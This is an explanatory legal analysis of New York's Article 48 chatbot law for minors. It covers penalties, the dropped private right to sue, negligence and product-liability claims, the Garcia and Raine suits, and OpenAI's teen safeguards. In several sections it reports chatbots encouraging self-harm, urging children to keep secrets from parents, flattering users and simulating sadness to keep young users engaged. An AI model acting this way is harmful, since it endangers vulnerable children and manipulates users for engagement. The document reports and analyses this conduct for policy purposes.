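Operators cannot use their terms of service to escape these remedies. Section 1802(3) voids any contract term meant to "waive, preclude, or burden" enforcement of liability under Article 48. It also voids terms that shift the liability to someone else in exchange for access to the operator's products. For example, a company could not make parents agree to pay its penalties if their child gave a false age. The rule covers contracts of adhesion, the take-it-or-leave-it agreements that most people accept when they open an account.

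The ban on shifting liability protects "any person", which could include a business that licenses a chatbot and offers it to its own customers. If the supplier is also an operator, a clause making that business pay for the supplier's violations may be void. The ban less clearly covers a supplier that provides only the underlying model and does not deal directly with users.

Section 1802(4) deals with companies that arrange their corporate structure to avoid paying. A court must impose "joint and several liability" on affiliated companies, so that the state can collect the full amount from any of them, if it finds two things:

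- In creating the structure, the affiliates took steps to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability".
- Those steps would frustrate recovery under Article 48.

Suppose a company puts its chatbot in a subsidiary with no assets while a sister company collects the subscription fees. If it did so to avoid Article 48, the state could collect from the sister company. An ordinary subsidiary set up for tax or management reasons would probably not meet the test, because the company must have acted both purposely and unreasonably. The rule would not help the state collect if the whole group had run out of money, which can happen to smaller companies, as Character Technologies' bankruptcy shows.

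The law is less clear about whether executives are liable. It defines a "responsible party" to include individuals who control an operator's compliance, but never uses the term again. The definition may be left over from an earlier plan to make executives liable. The attorney general could still try to hold an executive personally liable under section 63(12) of the Executive Law, as the office did in the *Orbital* case.

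### Would the penalties deter OpenAI?

The maximum penalty per violation is five times the maximum under the SAFE for Kids Act. Article 47's daily penalty increases with the length of the violation but not with the number of children affected. The table compares the maximum penalties for one violation that affects 1,000 children and lasts a year, assuming that courts count each child as a separate violation where the law sets a penalty per violation.

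| Law | Maximum rate | Maximum in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Article 48 | $25,000 per violation | $25 million |
| SAFE for Kids Act | $5,000 per violation | $5 million |
| Section 349, on deceptive practices | $5,000 per violation | $5 million |
| Article 47 | $15,000 a day | $5.475 million |

If courts count each affected child, the maximum penalty under Article 48 exceeds a full year of Article 47 penalties once a violation affects 220 children. If courts counted design features instead, the maximum for one feature would be less than two days of Article 47 penalties. OpenAI could face a higher rate than New York's. The eight states suing it want up to $50,000 per violation and the deletion of user data, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026).

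Having to pay $25 million could put a small companion app out of business. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said that its annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, or roughly $55 million a day. At that rate, OpenAI would take in $25 million in about 11 hours, and $75 million, the maximum if every reply is counted, in less than a day and a half.

But a case against OpenAI would probably involve far more than 1,000 users. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the states claim in their lawsuits that ChatGPT has nearly half of the American market. If OpenAI provided unsafe features to 100,000 New Yorkers whose ages it had not checked, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion, or about a month and a half of its revenue at the 2025 rate. A judge might order only a small fraction of that, but OpenAI could not be sure of this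 when deciding whether to settle.

The penalty will probably be most effective at getting companies to check ages, since checking one user costs a tiny fraction of $25,000. It will be less effective at getting them to remove the last traces of flattery from the version teenagers use, because that is difficult and a judge may be lenient with a company that tried.

For a company of OpenAI's size, court orders may be a stronger deterrent than fines. An injunction could force it to change or withdraw a product in one of its largest state markets, and an order to destroy a model could cost more than the penalties. Changes agreed in a settlement can also affect competitors. Levy reports that after Meta accepted new child safety measures in August, it quickly urged its rivals to adopt similar ones.

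## Can an injured child or a family sue?

An injured child almost certainly cannot sue under Article 48 itself, because section 1802 gives only the attorney general the power to enforce it. The family can still sue under older laws on negligence, deceptive business practices and defective products. From January 1, 2027, proof that a company broke Article 48 could strengthen such a case.

### The right to sue that lawmakers removed

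The original bill went further. In January 2026 the New York State Senate announced that companies breaking the ban could face civil action "by the affected user" as well as by the attorney general. The first draft, which Common Sense Media helped to develop, let anyone injured by a violation sue for actual damages, punitive damages (extra money meant to punish the defendant) and attorneys' fees. The fees mattered because people in American courts normally pay their own lawyers even when they win, so a family with a small claim may not find a lawyer to take it.

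The draft also made it easier to prove what caused an injury. If a chatbot encouraged users to harm themselves and they then did so, the court would presume that the chatbot had caused or contributed to the injury. A family would still have had to prove the encouragement, but the company would then have had to rebut the presumption with evidence that the encouragement made no difference.

The Assembly's March 23 version, which Common Sense Media also supported, kept both provisions. The Senate dropped them in its first amended version, which FastDemocracy dates to May 11, and the June amendments did not restore them.

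The Business Council had objected to both provisions in its May 9 memo. It argued that punitive damages, attorneys' fees and the presumption would attract lawyers seeking settlements rather than consumers who needed protection, and that small education companies and nonprofits would face the same lawsuits as large platforms. It wanted only the attorney general to enforce the law. It also complained that the draft required no "concrete, measurable injury". The draft allowed only people who had suffered an injury to sue, but it did not define "injury".

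This argument is strongest for the vaguer prohibitions, because a right to sue over any flattering reply could have produced thousands of cases in which nobody was hurt. The argument is much weaker for replies that encourage suicide or tell a child to keep secrets from adults, and lawmakers could have kept the right to sue for those alone.

No published explanation for the removal has been found. The memo came only two days before the amended version, and amendments usually take longer than that to negotiate, so the memo may have repeated objections lawmakers had already heard. The May 11 version also broadened the ban on flattery. Lawmakers may have found broad prohibitions easier to accept once only a public official could enforce them, though this is a guess.

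The January draft let an injured person sue a "responsible party". Lawmakers later removed that right, but the law still defines the term without using it. In June they took chatbot developers out of the definition, although by then it no longer had any effect. A court is unlikely to treat the unused definition as permission to sue executives under Article 48.

### What advocates said about the loss

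The bill's main supporters are not known to have publicly objected to the loss of the right to sue. Common Sense Media kept supporting the bill after the May 11 amendment, and its May 19 fact sheet described only enforcement by the attorney general. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) praised that enforcement when the bill passed and did not mention the right to sue. Advocates may have accepted the change to get the bill passed.

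Supporters of chatbot regulation often want private lawsuits. The *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill from the children's advocacy group Fairplay, would let people sue over violations of its privacy, data security and disclosure rules. Maine's attorney general, Aaron Frey, said that a private right of action has a "significant deterrent effect", according to a StateScoop report on S7263, a separate New York bill about chatbots that pose as licensed professionals.

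The lack of a private right of action matters most to a family whose case the attorney general does not take. A family cannot force the office to act, and even if the office sues and wins damages, the child may not receive any of the money.

### How California differs

Governor Newsom signed California's first companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, in October 2025, before the 2026 law that requires audits. Senate Bill 243 lets injured people sue for damages of at least $1,000, an injunction and attorney's fees, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Because of the minimum, a family can have a claim worth bringing without large medical bills.

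| | Article 48, January draft | Article 48 as enacted | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an injured person sue? | Yes | No express right | Yes |
| Damages for that person | Actual and punitive | None by private lawsuit | At least $1,000 |
| Attorneys' fees | Yes | None by private lawsuit | Yes |
| Main duties | Withhold unsafe features from minors and unchecked users | The same, with an amended list of features | Disclose that the chatbot is an AI; prevent self-harm content; protect known minors |

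California's right to sue covers narrower duties. A parent there could sue if a companion chatbot had no procedure for handling talk of suicide and a child was hurt as a result, but SB 243 does not ban flattery or claims of human emotion. New York bans more conduct, but fewer people can enforce its ban. In March 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* still listed New York with California and Washington as states whose chatbot bills or laws included a private right of action.

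A New York family probably could not sue under California's SB 243 just because OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco, since the law protects people who use companion chatbots in California.

### Could a court find an unwritten right?

New York courts sometimes allow private lawsuits under a statute that does not mention them. In *Sheehy v. Big Flats Community Day* (1989), the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, set out three questions for deciding when to do so:

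1. Is the plaintiff one of the people the legislature meant the statute to benefit?
2. Would a private right to sue promote the statute's purpose?
3. Would that right be consistent with the way the legislature chose to enforce the statute?

A child in New York who received a forbidden reply would easily pass the first test, since the title of Article 48 refers to minors. The second test also favours the child, because more lawsuits would give companies more reason to comply.

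The claim would probably fail the third test. The legislature gave enforcement to the attorney general and listed that office's remedies in detail. It also considered a private right to sue and took it out, so a judge who allowed the claim would be giving families a right that lawmakers had decided to withhold.

*Sheehy* shows how important the third test is. The plaintiff was a 17-year-old who drank at a community event and was then hit by a car. The court would not let her sue under the law against selling alcohol to minors, because the legislature had decided who could sue over such sales and had left out the underage drinker. In *Uhr v. East Greenbush Central School District* (1999), the same court refused to let a student sue over a missed scoliosis check. The law requiring the check existed for students' benefit, but the court refused because the legislature had left enforcement to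 the state education commissioner.

### Using a violation to prove negligence

A negligence claim is more promising. The plaintiff must prove that the company owed the child a duty of care, that it failed to meet this duty, and that the failure caused an injury. Such a claim doesn't depend on Article 48, but the law could help show that the company failed to meet its duty.

Under New York's doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a state statute that imposes a specific safety duty can itself count as negligence. The plaintiff must belong to the group the statute protects and must have suffered the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. A teenager who harmed herself after a chatbot encouraged it would fit both conditions well, but one who became vain after months of compliments would not.

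The company would reply that the family is using negligence to get around the missing right to sue. Judges have sometimes accepted that argument, particularly when the statute created a new duty. The family would answer that companies already had to take reasonable care in designing products, and that Article 48 only clarifies what that requires.

The Court of Appeals accepted a related argument in *Assured Guaranty v. J.P. Morgan* (2011). Only the attorney general can sue under the Martin Act, New York's securities fraud law, but the court held that investors could still bring ordinary claims that did not depend entirely on that act. A complaint that alleges only a breach of Article 48 will therefore probably fail. A negligence complaint has a much better chance if it would make sense without Article 48 and cites the breach as evidence.

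Even negligence per se would not prove causation. The company could still argue that the child would have come to harm without the chatbot. But in New York, suicide does not automatically break the chain of causation. In *Fuller v. Preis* (1974), the Court of Appeals let a jury decide whether a car accident had led to a surgeon's suicide about seven months later.

### Deceptive practices

Section 349 of the General Business Law lets private people sue. The plaintiff must show that a company's conduct was aimed at consumers, that it was misleading in a way that mattered, and that it caused a loss. The minimum award is $50. If the company acted knowingly, a court can triple the actual damages up to $1,000. It can also order the company to pay the plaintiff's lawyers.

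Breaking Article 48 is not enough for such a claim, because a company can break it without misleading anyone, for example by offering a chatbot that flatters a child. A company would be easier to sue if it told parents that its chatbot for teenagers never discusses self-harm when its own tests showed that it does.

Parents would also have to show more than that they would not have paid for the chatbot had they known the truth. The Court of Appeals rejected that argument about cigarettes in *Small v. Lorillard Tobacco* (1999) because the smokers treated the deception itself as the injury. A family could instead try to show that it paid extra for a safety feature that did not work. Section 349 is therefore better suited to misleading safety claims than to a child's physical injuries.

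### Defective products

Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if the maker was careful. This kind of claim is attractive to families, who may not be able to prove what a company's engineers knew. In New York, a plaintiff who alleges a defective design generally has to show that the product was not reasonably safe, that a safer design was feasible, and that the defect was a substantial cause of the injury.

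Article 48 could help most with the second of these requirements. A company would struggle to argue that a safer design was impossible if it already offered New York teenagers a version of its chatbot with no romantic persona and no memory of personal matters, but gave the ordinary version to a 15-year-old whose age it had never checked.

The family must first persuade the court that a chatbot is a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reports that courts increasingly ask whether a particular feature works like the components, warnings or safeguards that product liability already covers, rather than whether software in general is a product. It adds that even a company that wins on this point may first have to hand over extensive records about its design decisions, testing and risk assessments.

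One precedent works against New York families. In July 2025, a state appeals court dismissed product liability claims against social media companies over the 2022 mass shooting at a Buffalo supermarket. The court relied mainly on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. That defence is weaker for a chatbot company, because its own system writes the replies.

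### Character.AI: a product, or speech?

The best-known ruling on this question comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, formed an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot and died by suicide. The defendants were Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Garcia alleged product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive practices.

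In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The headline *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) makes the decision sound more final than it was.

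Lawyers have since described the ruling differently. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) reports that the court treated the app as a product and allowed claims against a supplier of the underlying technology to continue. Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* says the product question remained open. Both descriptions are defensible because Conway accepted that the app was a product for the purpose of letting the claims continue, but no jury or appeals court tested that conclusion.

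Character.AI and Google settled this case and several others, including one from a New York family, in January 2026, before any court had ruled on whether the chatbot was defective. *Garcia* does not bind New York judges, but its distinction between design and ideas could help families there, because Article 48 describes each of its twelve prohibitions as a "design feature". A company being sued would answer that most of the prohibitions concern what the chatbot says, despite that label.

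The bankruptcy of Character.AI's maker also complicates new claims against Character.AI, because bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits and makes claimants share whatever money is left. A family might do better to sue Google, if it can show that Google contributed to Character.AI's design.

### Where *Raine v. OpenAI* stands

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. They claim wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). California accepts this consumer-expectation test for defective design, while New York courts put more weight on whether a safer design was feasible.

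OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the 16-year-old's death. Its court filing said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). The presumption in New York's January draft was written for this kind of dispute. OpenAI would have had to prove that any encouragement from the chatbot did not contribute to the death. Without the presumption, the parents have to prove that it did.

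No ruling has settled the main questions in the case. In February 2026, a California court grouped *Raine* with other lawsuits under one San Francisco judge, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' breakdown of eight of the 12 cases: five alleged wrongful death, two involved minors, and four relied on negligence per se. If the judge accepts the negligence per se theory, the decision will not bind New York courts, but lawyers there will cite it.

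The litigation is growing quickly. At a hearing in July, lawyers said the number of suits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more, and the judge began planning for a process that could take years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). On October 16, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that also represents the Raines, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix (2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*) counted five new private suits that week, alongside those from the eight states. A search through December 6, 2026, found no verdict against OpenAI over a user's suicide.

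Families who sue elsewhere may not have to wait for the litigation in San Francisco to end. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause a wrongful death suit against OpenAI while a related state case continued, because the law allows such a pause only in "exceptional" circumstances (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

### What a New York family could add in 2027

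Suppose that in March 2027 a 15-year-old in Buffalo tells a chatbot that he is thinking about hurting himself. It advises him not to tell his parents, and he injures himself that night. His family could sue for negligence and defective design, and allege that the operator violated Article 48's ban on encouraging secrecy.

That would let the family argue that the risk was foreseeable because lawmakers had already identified this behaviour as dangerous to children. If the company had never checked the boy's age, it also could not defend itself by saying it thought he was an adult, because Article 48 also protects users whose age has not been checked. The family would still have to show that the boy would probably have avoided the injury if the chatbot had sent him to his parents instead.

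If the boy's conversations began in October 2026, those from before Article 48 took effect could still support an ordinary negligence claim and show how he came to trust the chatbot.

A case by the attorney general could also help a family's lawsuit. If a court found after a full hearing that a chatbot had an unsafe feature, New York law might stop the company from disputing that finding again in the family's case. A settlement would usually help less, because companies often settle without admitting a violation.

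The company may point to a clause in its terms of service that sends disputes to private arbitration, but children can usually cancel contracts they made before turning 18. Article 48's ban on waivers may not help the family, because it covers liability for breaking that article and they would be suing under other laws.

A family whose child has died generally has two years from the death to bring a wrongful death claim in New York. Most injury claims have a three-year deadline, and for an injured child the three years usually do not start until the child turns 18. New York's wrongful death law has traditionally compensated relatives for financial losses but not for grief. Because a teenager rarely supports a household, the family may recover less than it expects. Hochul has vetoed several bills that would have changed this rule. The child's estate can separately claim for pain the child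 suffered before dying.

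## How are OpenAI and other companies changing their products for New York minors?

No company is known to have announced a product change in response to Article 48. Searches up to December 6, 2026, less than four weeks before the law is due to apply, found no statement from OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta, Google, Anthropic, xAI or Snap about how it will comply. Several of these companies have tightened their rules for teenagers since 2025. The new rules overlap with New York's list of unsafe features but leave out much of it, and they are not evidence that any company is complying with the law.

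The closest thing to a response from the large companies comes from their trade group, Tech:NYC. According to Brinsa, the group called the law deeply flawed and said companies might also have to restrict coding assistants.

### The operator's options

Popular AI describes a choice between removing the unsafe features for New York users and confirming that users who want them are adults. An operator could also bar minors, or build one version for teenagers and use it nationwide.

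| Option | What the operator needs | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the unsafe features for everyone in New York | A restricted version and a way to tell who is in the state | Adults lose memory of personal matters, role-play as human characters and replies framed as opinions |
| Keep the features for checked adults | The same, plus a permitted age check | Adults must pass a check or accept the restricted version |
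| Bar minors | An age check for every New Yorker who gets the unsafe features | Minors lose the whole product |
| Use one teenage mode nationwide | A restricted version and a way to sort users by age | Teenagers elsewhere lose features that their own states may allow |

Removing the features for everyone in New York is the only option that requires no age data. It would suit a homework app, which gains little from remembering a child's worries, better than a general assistant, because adults in New York would get a worse product than adults in New Jersey. The maker of a companion app would have almost nothing left to sell and might prefer to stop offering the app in New York.

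A company that limits its product to adults in its terms of service must still check each New Yorker's age or give them the restricted version. If it builds a reliable check, it can use the result to give teenagers a safer version instead of turning them away. The Business Council expected many companies to turn them away anyway. OpenAI is unlikely to do so, since it argued in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* that teenagers should be able to use ChatGPT for learning and creative work.

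A company with one teenage mode for the whole country doesn't have to build and test a separate version for each state, and a mistake about a teenager's location no longer matters. But the mode covers only users the company treats as teenagers. Adults in New York whose age the company hasn't checked still need different treatment, unless it wants to check every adult in the country. A large general-purpose operator will therefore probably use one teenage mode in all states and a special rule for New York adults whose age it hasn't checked.

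Small operators face the same choice with fewer staff. Popular AI notes that the law does not expressly ban people from running a model privately on their own computers, but a hobbyist who offers a self-hosted companion to the public may become an operator.

### What a restricted version requires

A company can estimate where a user is from an internet address, a phone's location or a billing address, but none of these is exact. Near a state border, an internet address can place a phone in the wrong state, and a VPN hides the user's real internet address. A cautious operator would apply the restricted version whenever any signal points to New York, which would also restrict some people in neighbouring states.

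The easiest way to change what a chatbot writes is to give the model written instructions that the user does not see. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks such instructions by authority. Only OpenAI can set "system"-level rules, and neither users nor outside developers can override them. The document lists a user's age as one reason to vary these rules and also allows for changes required by local law. OpenAI could therefore add New York rules without training a new model.

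In the same document, OpenAI commits to being open about significant changes in its models' behaviour, including changes made because of local laws. If it honours that commitment, it should publicly disclose any substantially different version for New York. It has not announced one so far, but it may still be deciding or expect a later starting date.

Models do not always follow their instructions, and OpenAI acknowledges in the document that its released models do not yet fully reflect it. An operator can add an output filter, a second program that reads each draft reply and blocks or rewrites the bad ones. Filters work best on content that is recognizable without context, such as sexually explicit text. They are much worse suited to flattery, because whether "This is excellent work" is flattery depends on how good the work is.

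Suppose New York teenagers receive a million replies a day from one chatbot, and 2% of them are flattering. A filter that catches 95% of the flattering replies would let through 1,000 a day. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless replies, it would block or rewrite 9,800 of them a day. A stricter filter would let through fewer flattering replies but wrongly flag more harmless ones.

Testing can also miss rare violations. If an operator runs 300 test conversations and finds no violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. For a chatbot that holds 100,000 conversations a day with New York teenagers, that could mean up to about 1,000 conversations with violations each day. Each new model also needs new tests, because an update can bring back a problem that the previous version no longer had.

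Businesses that build chatbots on another company's model have to do much of this work themselves. OpenAI offers developers ready-made safety policies for younger users, which may save time. But it wrote them for teenagers in general, so a developer cannot assume they cover praise, opinions or a twelve-hour limit on personal information.

### How OpenAI decides who is a teenager

OpenAI introduced its current teen mode in ChatGPT on August 18, 2026, ten weeks before Hochul signed Article 48. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places users in this mode if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT for Teens*, lists the mode as available on free and paid personal plans.

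The estimate comes from an age prediction system that uses the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how long the account has existed (OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*). The prediction can override the date of birth a user entered at sign-up, and it can change later, so ChatGPT may start treating an adult's existing account as a teenager's.

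OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* says the company defaults to the under-18 experience when it is unsure of a user's age, and describes asking for ID as a privacy compromise for adults that is worth making. OpenAI's help page on age prediction gives no error rate and says only that the system is "not perfect".

If the system places an adult in the teenage version, they can verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. OpenAI says it never receives the photographs, only a date of birth or an age estimate, and that it stops predicting the age of anyone who passes the check. The change to the adult version can take up to an hour to appear.

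OpenAI sends people to Persona mainly when it suspects that they are minors, and its account settings do not offer verification to people already classed as 18 or older. New York's Article 48, by contrast, requires a permitted age check for everyone who gets the unsafe features, even people who are obviously adults. OpenAI can rely on its age predictions for those adults only if its prediction system counts as a permitted method, and its help pages do not mention certification under the SAFE rules.

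Another difficulty is that Persona can take up to seven days to delete an ID or selfie, while Article 48 requires operators to delete the information immediately after the check. Unless another law requires Persona to keep the images, OpenAI will probably need a faster deletion process for New York.

The age prediction system relies on account signals, so it cannot work for people who use ChatGPT without logging in. Robbie Torney and Jenny Radesky raised this gap for Common Sense Media on the day of the launch, asking in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age.

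OpenAI can also turn off a teenager's protections too early. When it concludes that a user has turned 18, it gives about a week's notice and then removes the protections, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. A 16-year-old mistaken for an adult can correct the error by verifying their age, but a teenager who prefers the adult version has little reason to, and a parent cannot do it for them. A parent in New York could still write to OpenAI with the child's age, which might give the company actual knowledge that the user is a minor and so end the company's legal protection.

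OpenAI has a commercial reason to move adults out of the teenage version. It shows no advertisements to teenagers on any plan, according to its *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, but may show them to adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. An adult who stays in the teenage version on one of those plans therefore brings in no advertising revenue. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* also gives a reason of principle, presenting its age prediction system as a way to "treat adults like adults".

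### The rules ChatGPT follows with teenagers

OpenAI added a set of principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec on December 18, 2025, after showing them to outside experts that included the American Psychological Association. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists the subjects on which models should take extra care:

- suicide and self-harm
- romantic or sexualized role-play, and explicit content
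- dangerous activities and substances
- body image and disordered eating
- requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour

The models should also encourage teenagers to rely on people offline, and send them to emergency services if a danger is imminent.

The August 2026 update went further towards meeting New York's requirements. ChatGPT should no longer use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The teenage version also reminds users that they are talking to an AI and encourages them to take breaks.

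These rules describe intended behaviour. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reported that the safeguards cannot guarantee every response will be appropriate.

Parents can add controls by linking their account to their child's. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, they can then set hours when the child cannot use ChatGPT, turn off voice or image generation, and decide whether the chatbot may use saved memories. Parents cannot read the child's conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if trained reviewers see a serious sign of self-harm or disordered eating. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said the company aims to send alerts within an hour (Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen*).

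The controls are optional, and either the parent or the teenager can end the link at any time, though OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does. Torney and Radesky argue that parental controls do not help most families, because people do not understand or do not adopt them. A more basic objection in New York is that letting parents choose whether to allow an unsafe feature does not make it lawful.

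Linking a parent's and a teenager's accounts turns on a safeguard called "Reduce sensitive content", which covers sexual and romantic role-play among other subjects. Some parents can turn it off. OpenAI says the teenager's other protections stay in place, but doesn't specify whether the chatbot would still refuse romantic role-play. In New York, it will have to refuse even when the safeguard is off.

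OpenAI can also use a linked teenager's conversations to improve its models unless someone changes the default setting. This could matter if the state asked a court to order the destruction of algorithms.

### How the teenage version compares with the list

The table compares OpenAI's announced measures with the twelve unsafe features in the text published by the New York State Senate. "Met on paper" means that a published rule or safeguard covers the subject, though ChatGPT may not always follow it.

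| Unsafe feature | What OpenAI has announced for teenagers | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Suggesting the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions | It should not imply feelings or consciousness | Partly met; no announced ban on playing human characters |
| (b) Implying a relationship or a role of authority | No romantic language; no encouragement of emotional dependence | Partly met; professional and authority roles not addressed |
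| (c) Personal opinions or emotional appeals | No implied feelings; nothing on opinions | Not met for opinions |
| (d) Flattery or sycophancy | Nothing specific; users can raise warmth and enthusiasm | Cannot be judged without tests |
| (e) Unasked emotional questions | Nothing specific | Cannot be judged without tests |
| (f) Using older health or personal information | Saved memories on by default where available, except in some regions | Not met where memory is on |
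| (g) Deceiving minors about its non-sentient nature | Reminders that ChatGPT is an AI; no implied consciousness | Met on paper |
| (h) Other features the attorney general adds by rule | Not applicable | Nothing to meet yet |
| (i) Promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse | Extra safeguards on each subject | Met on paper |
| (j) Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help | Encouragement of offline support; care with requests for secrecy | Largely met on paper |
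| (k) Pursuing engagement over safety guardrails | Break reminders and optional quiet hours | Cannot be judged from outside |
| (l) Sexually explicit content | Safeguards against explicit content and sexualized role-play | Met on paper |

OpenAI's rules match New York's law most closely on the dangers that worry both the company and the state. They match it less closely on features that make a chatbot pleasant or convenient, which OpenAI offers to teenagers as benefits.

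OpenAI's principle on secrecy partly matches Article 48. It applies when a teenager asks for help hiding unsafe behaviour, whereas Article 48 covers a chatbot that encourages a child to keep their conversations secret, even if nothing unsafe has happened. A model that follows the broader instruction to promote offline relationships should rarely encourage such secrecy.

### Memory is the clearest conflict

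Saved memories let ChatGPT personalize new conversations using what a person told it in earlier ones. Article 48 forbids using personal details this way for minors and for users whose age has not been checked.

The memory setting is on by default for teenagers with linked accounts wherever it is available, though OpenAI notes that it may be off by default in some regions, so the company can already change the setting by region. Engadget attributes the difference to local regulations. OpenAI does not name the regions, and nothing indicates that New York is one. Turning the setting off by default would not be enough in New York, because a teenager or parent could turn it back on. OpenAI would have to make memory unavailable or limit what it stores.

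Even if a company removed saved memories, its chatbot could still use old personal details, because the model receives a conversation's earlier messages each time it writes a reply. If a student continues Monday's conversation on Tuesday, the model receives Monday's personal details, which are more than twelve hours old. Brinsa therefore advises operators to examine what information the model receives for each response, including anything retrieved from earlier conversations.

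When a conversation grows too long for the model to process, OpenAI's ChatGPT already leaves out some of the history and keeps the newest and most relevant parts. An operator could use a similar method to leave out personal messages after twelve hours. A 17-year-old who spends two evenings on a college essay about her grandmother's death would then have to paste in the draft again on the second evening and explain again what it was about.

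A more selective system would try to filter out personal matters. It could remember that a student prefers short answers but forget that he is being bullied. Many useful facts are harder to classify. Repeated mistakes with fractions might be an ordinary observation about schoolwork, while the dyslexia behind them is clearly personal and probably health information. A tutor that tracks a child's progress over months needs both. An operator that cannot reliably tell them apart will be safer turning memory off for these users.

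Article 48 may also restrict ChatGPT's Health feature, which lets eligible American teenagers connect data from Apple Health and supported medical records. The feature is on by default, but each teenager has to choose a source and grant permission. The article limits the use of health information "acquired from the user". OpenAI could argue that it acquires these records from Apple or a hospital. The attorney general could answer that the information comes from the user, who chose to share it. If the attorney general is right, OpenAI largely could not offer New York minors a feature built to use health data over time.

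A serious argument for restricting memory is that it can encourage attachment to a chatbot. Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that memory is among ChatGPT's "most attachment-driving design features", and that users are less likely to form a relationship with a chatbot that remembers less. Engadget's writer thought a Drexel University study appeared to support this. The study identified personalization and memory as features that make it hard for young people to separate themselves from what feels like a real relationship. This early evidence does not establish how many teenagers become attached because of memory or how much harm follows. Engadget still recommends that parents consider turning memory off.

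### Praise, warmth and opinions

ChatGPT lets teenagers choose a base style such as "friendly" and raise the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI now lets users customize how enthusiastic ChatGPT is* reports that OpenAI added the warmth and enthusiasm settings in December 2025, with the options "More", "Less" and "Default" for each. The company announced them one day after it published its principles for teenagers.

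A setting that asks for more enthusiasm plausibly makes exaggerated praise more likely, although a chatbot can greet a student cheerfully and still tell her that her proof is wrong. OpenAI's announcements about the teenage version do not mention flattery. Torney and Radesky see a tension between the setting and the rule against implying feelings, because a warm voice can affect a teenager emotionally whatever the chatbot says about what it is. OpenAI presents the options as a way to make ChatGPT feel personal without blurring the line between a tool and a human relationship.

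If a teenager chose the most enthusiastic setting and received flattery, OpenAI could not use that choice as a defence under Article 48. OpenAI could easily hide the setting from New York minors and users whose age it has not checked, and they would lose little. This would not remove flattery from the ordinary style, because that flattery comes from the model's training.

Instructions should work better against opinions than against flattery, because the ban on opinions mostly restricts phrasing. But ordinary English is full of phrases such as "I'd go with the other one", and a model that has learned to write naturally will keep producing them. OpenAI has announced no rule against such phrases for teenagers, probably because few people outside New York consider them dangerous.

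Emotional remarks need similar care. Brinsa gives the example of a study assistant that acknowledges an assignment is frustrating when the student hasn't mentioned frustration. Most teachers would consider that kind, but under feature (e) it could be unsolicited content about the user's emotions. Brinsa contrasts it with an assistant that creates an emotional obligation by suggesting it needs the student to come back. The bill's sponsor was concerned with that second kind of behaviour, and described in a memo chatbots that simulate sadness when young users abandon them.

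### What tests have measured

No known published test has measured a current chatbot against New York's full list. The available tests cover only parts of it, and most are older than the products now on sale.

OpenAI has begun to include evaluations for under-18 users in its system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. The evaluations test how models respond to difficult prompts about self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and services, and sexual content. This helps with features (i) and (l), but not with flattery, opinions or memory, which OpenAI's description of the evaluations does not mention.

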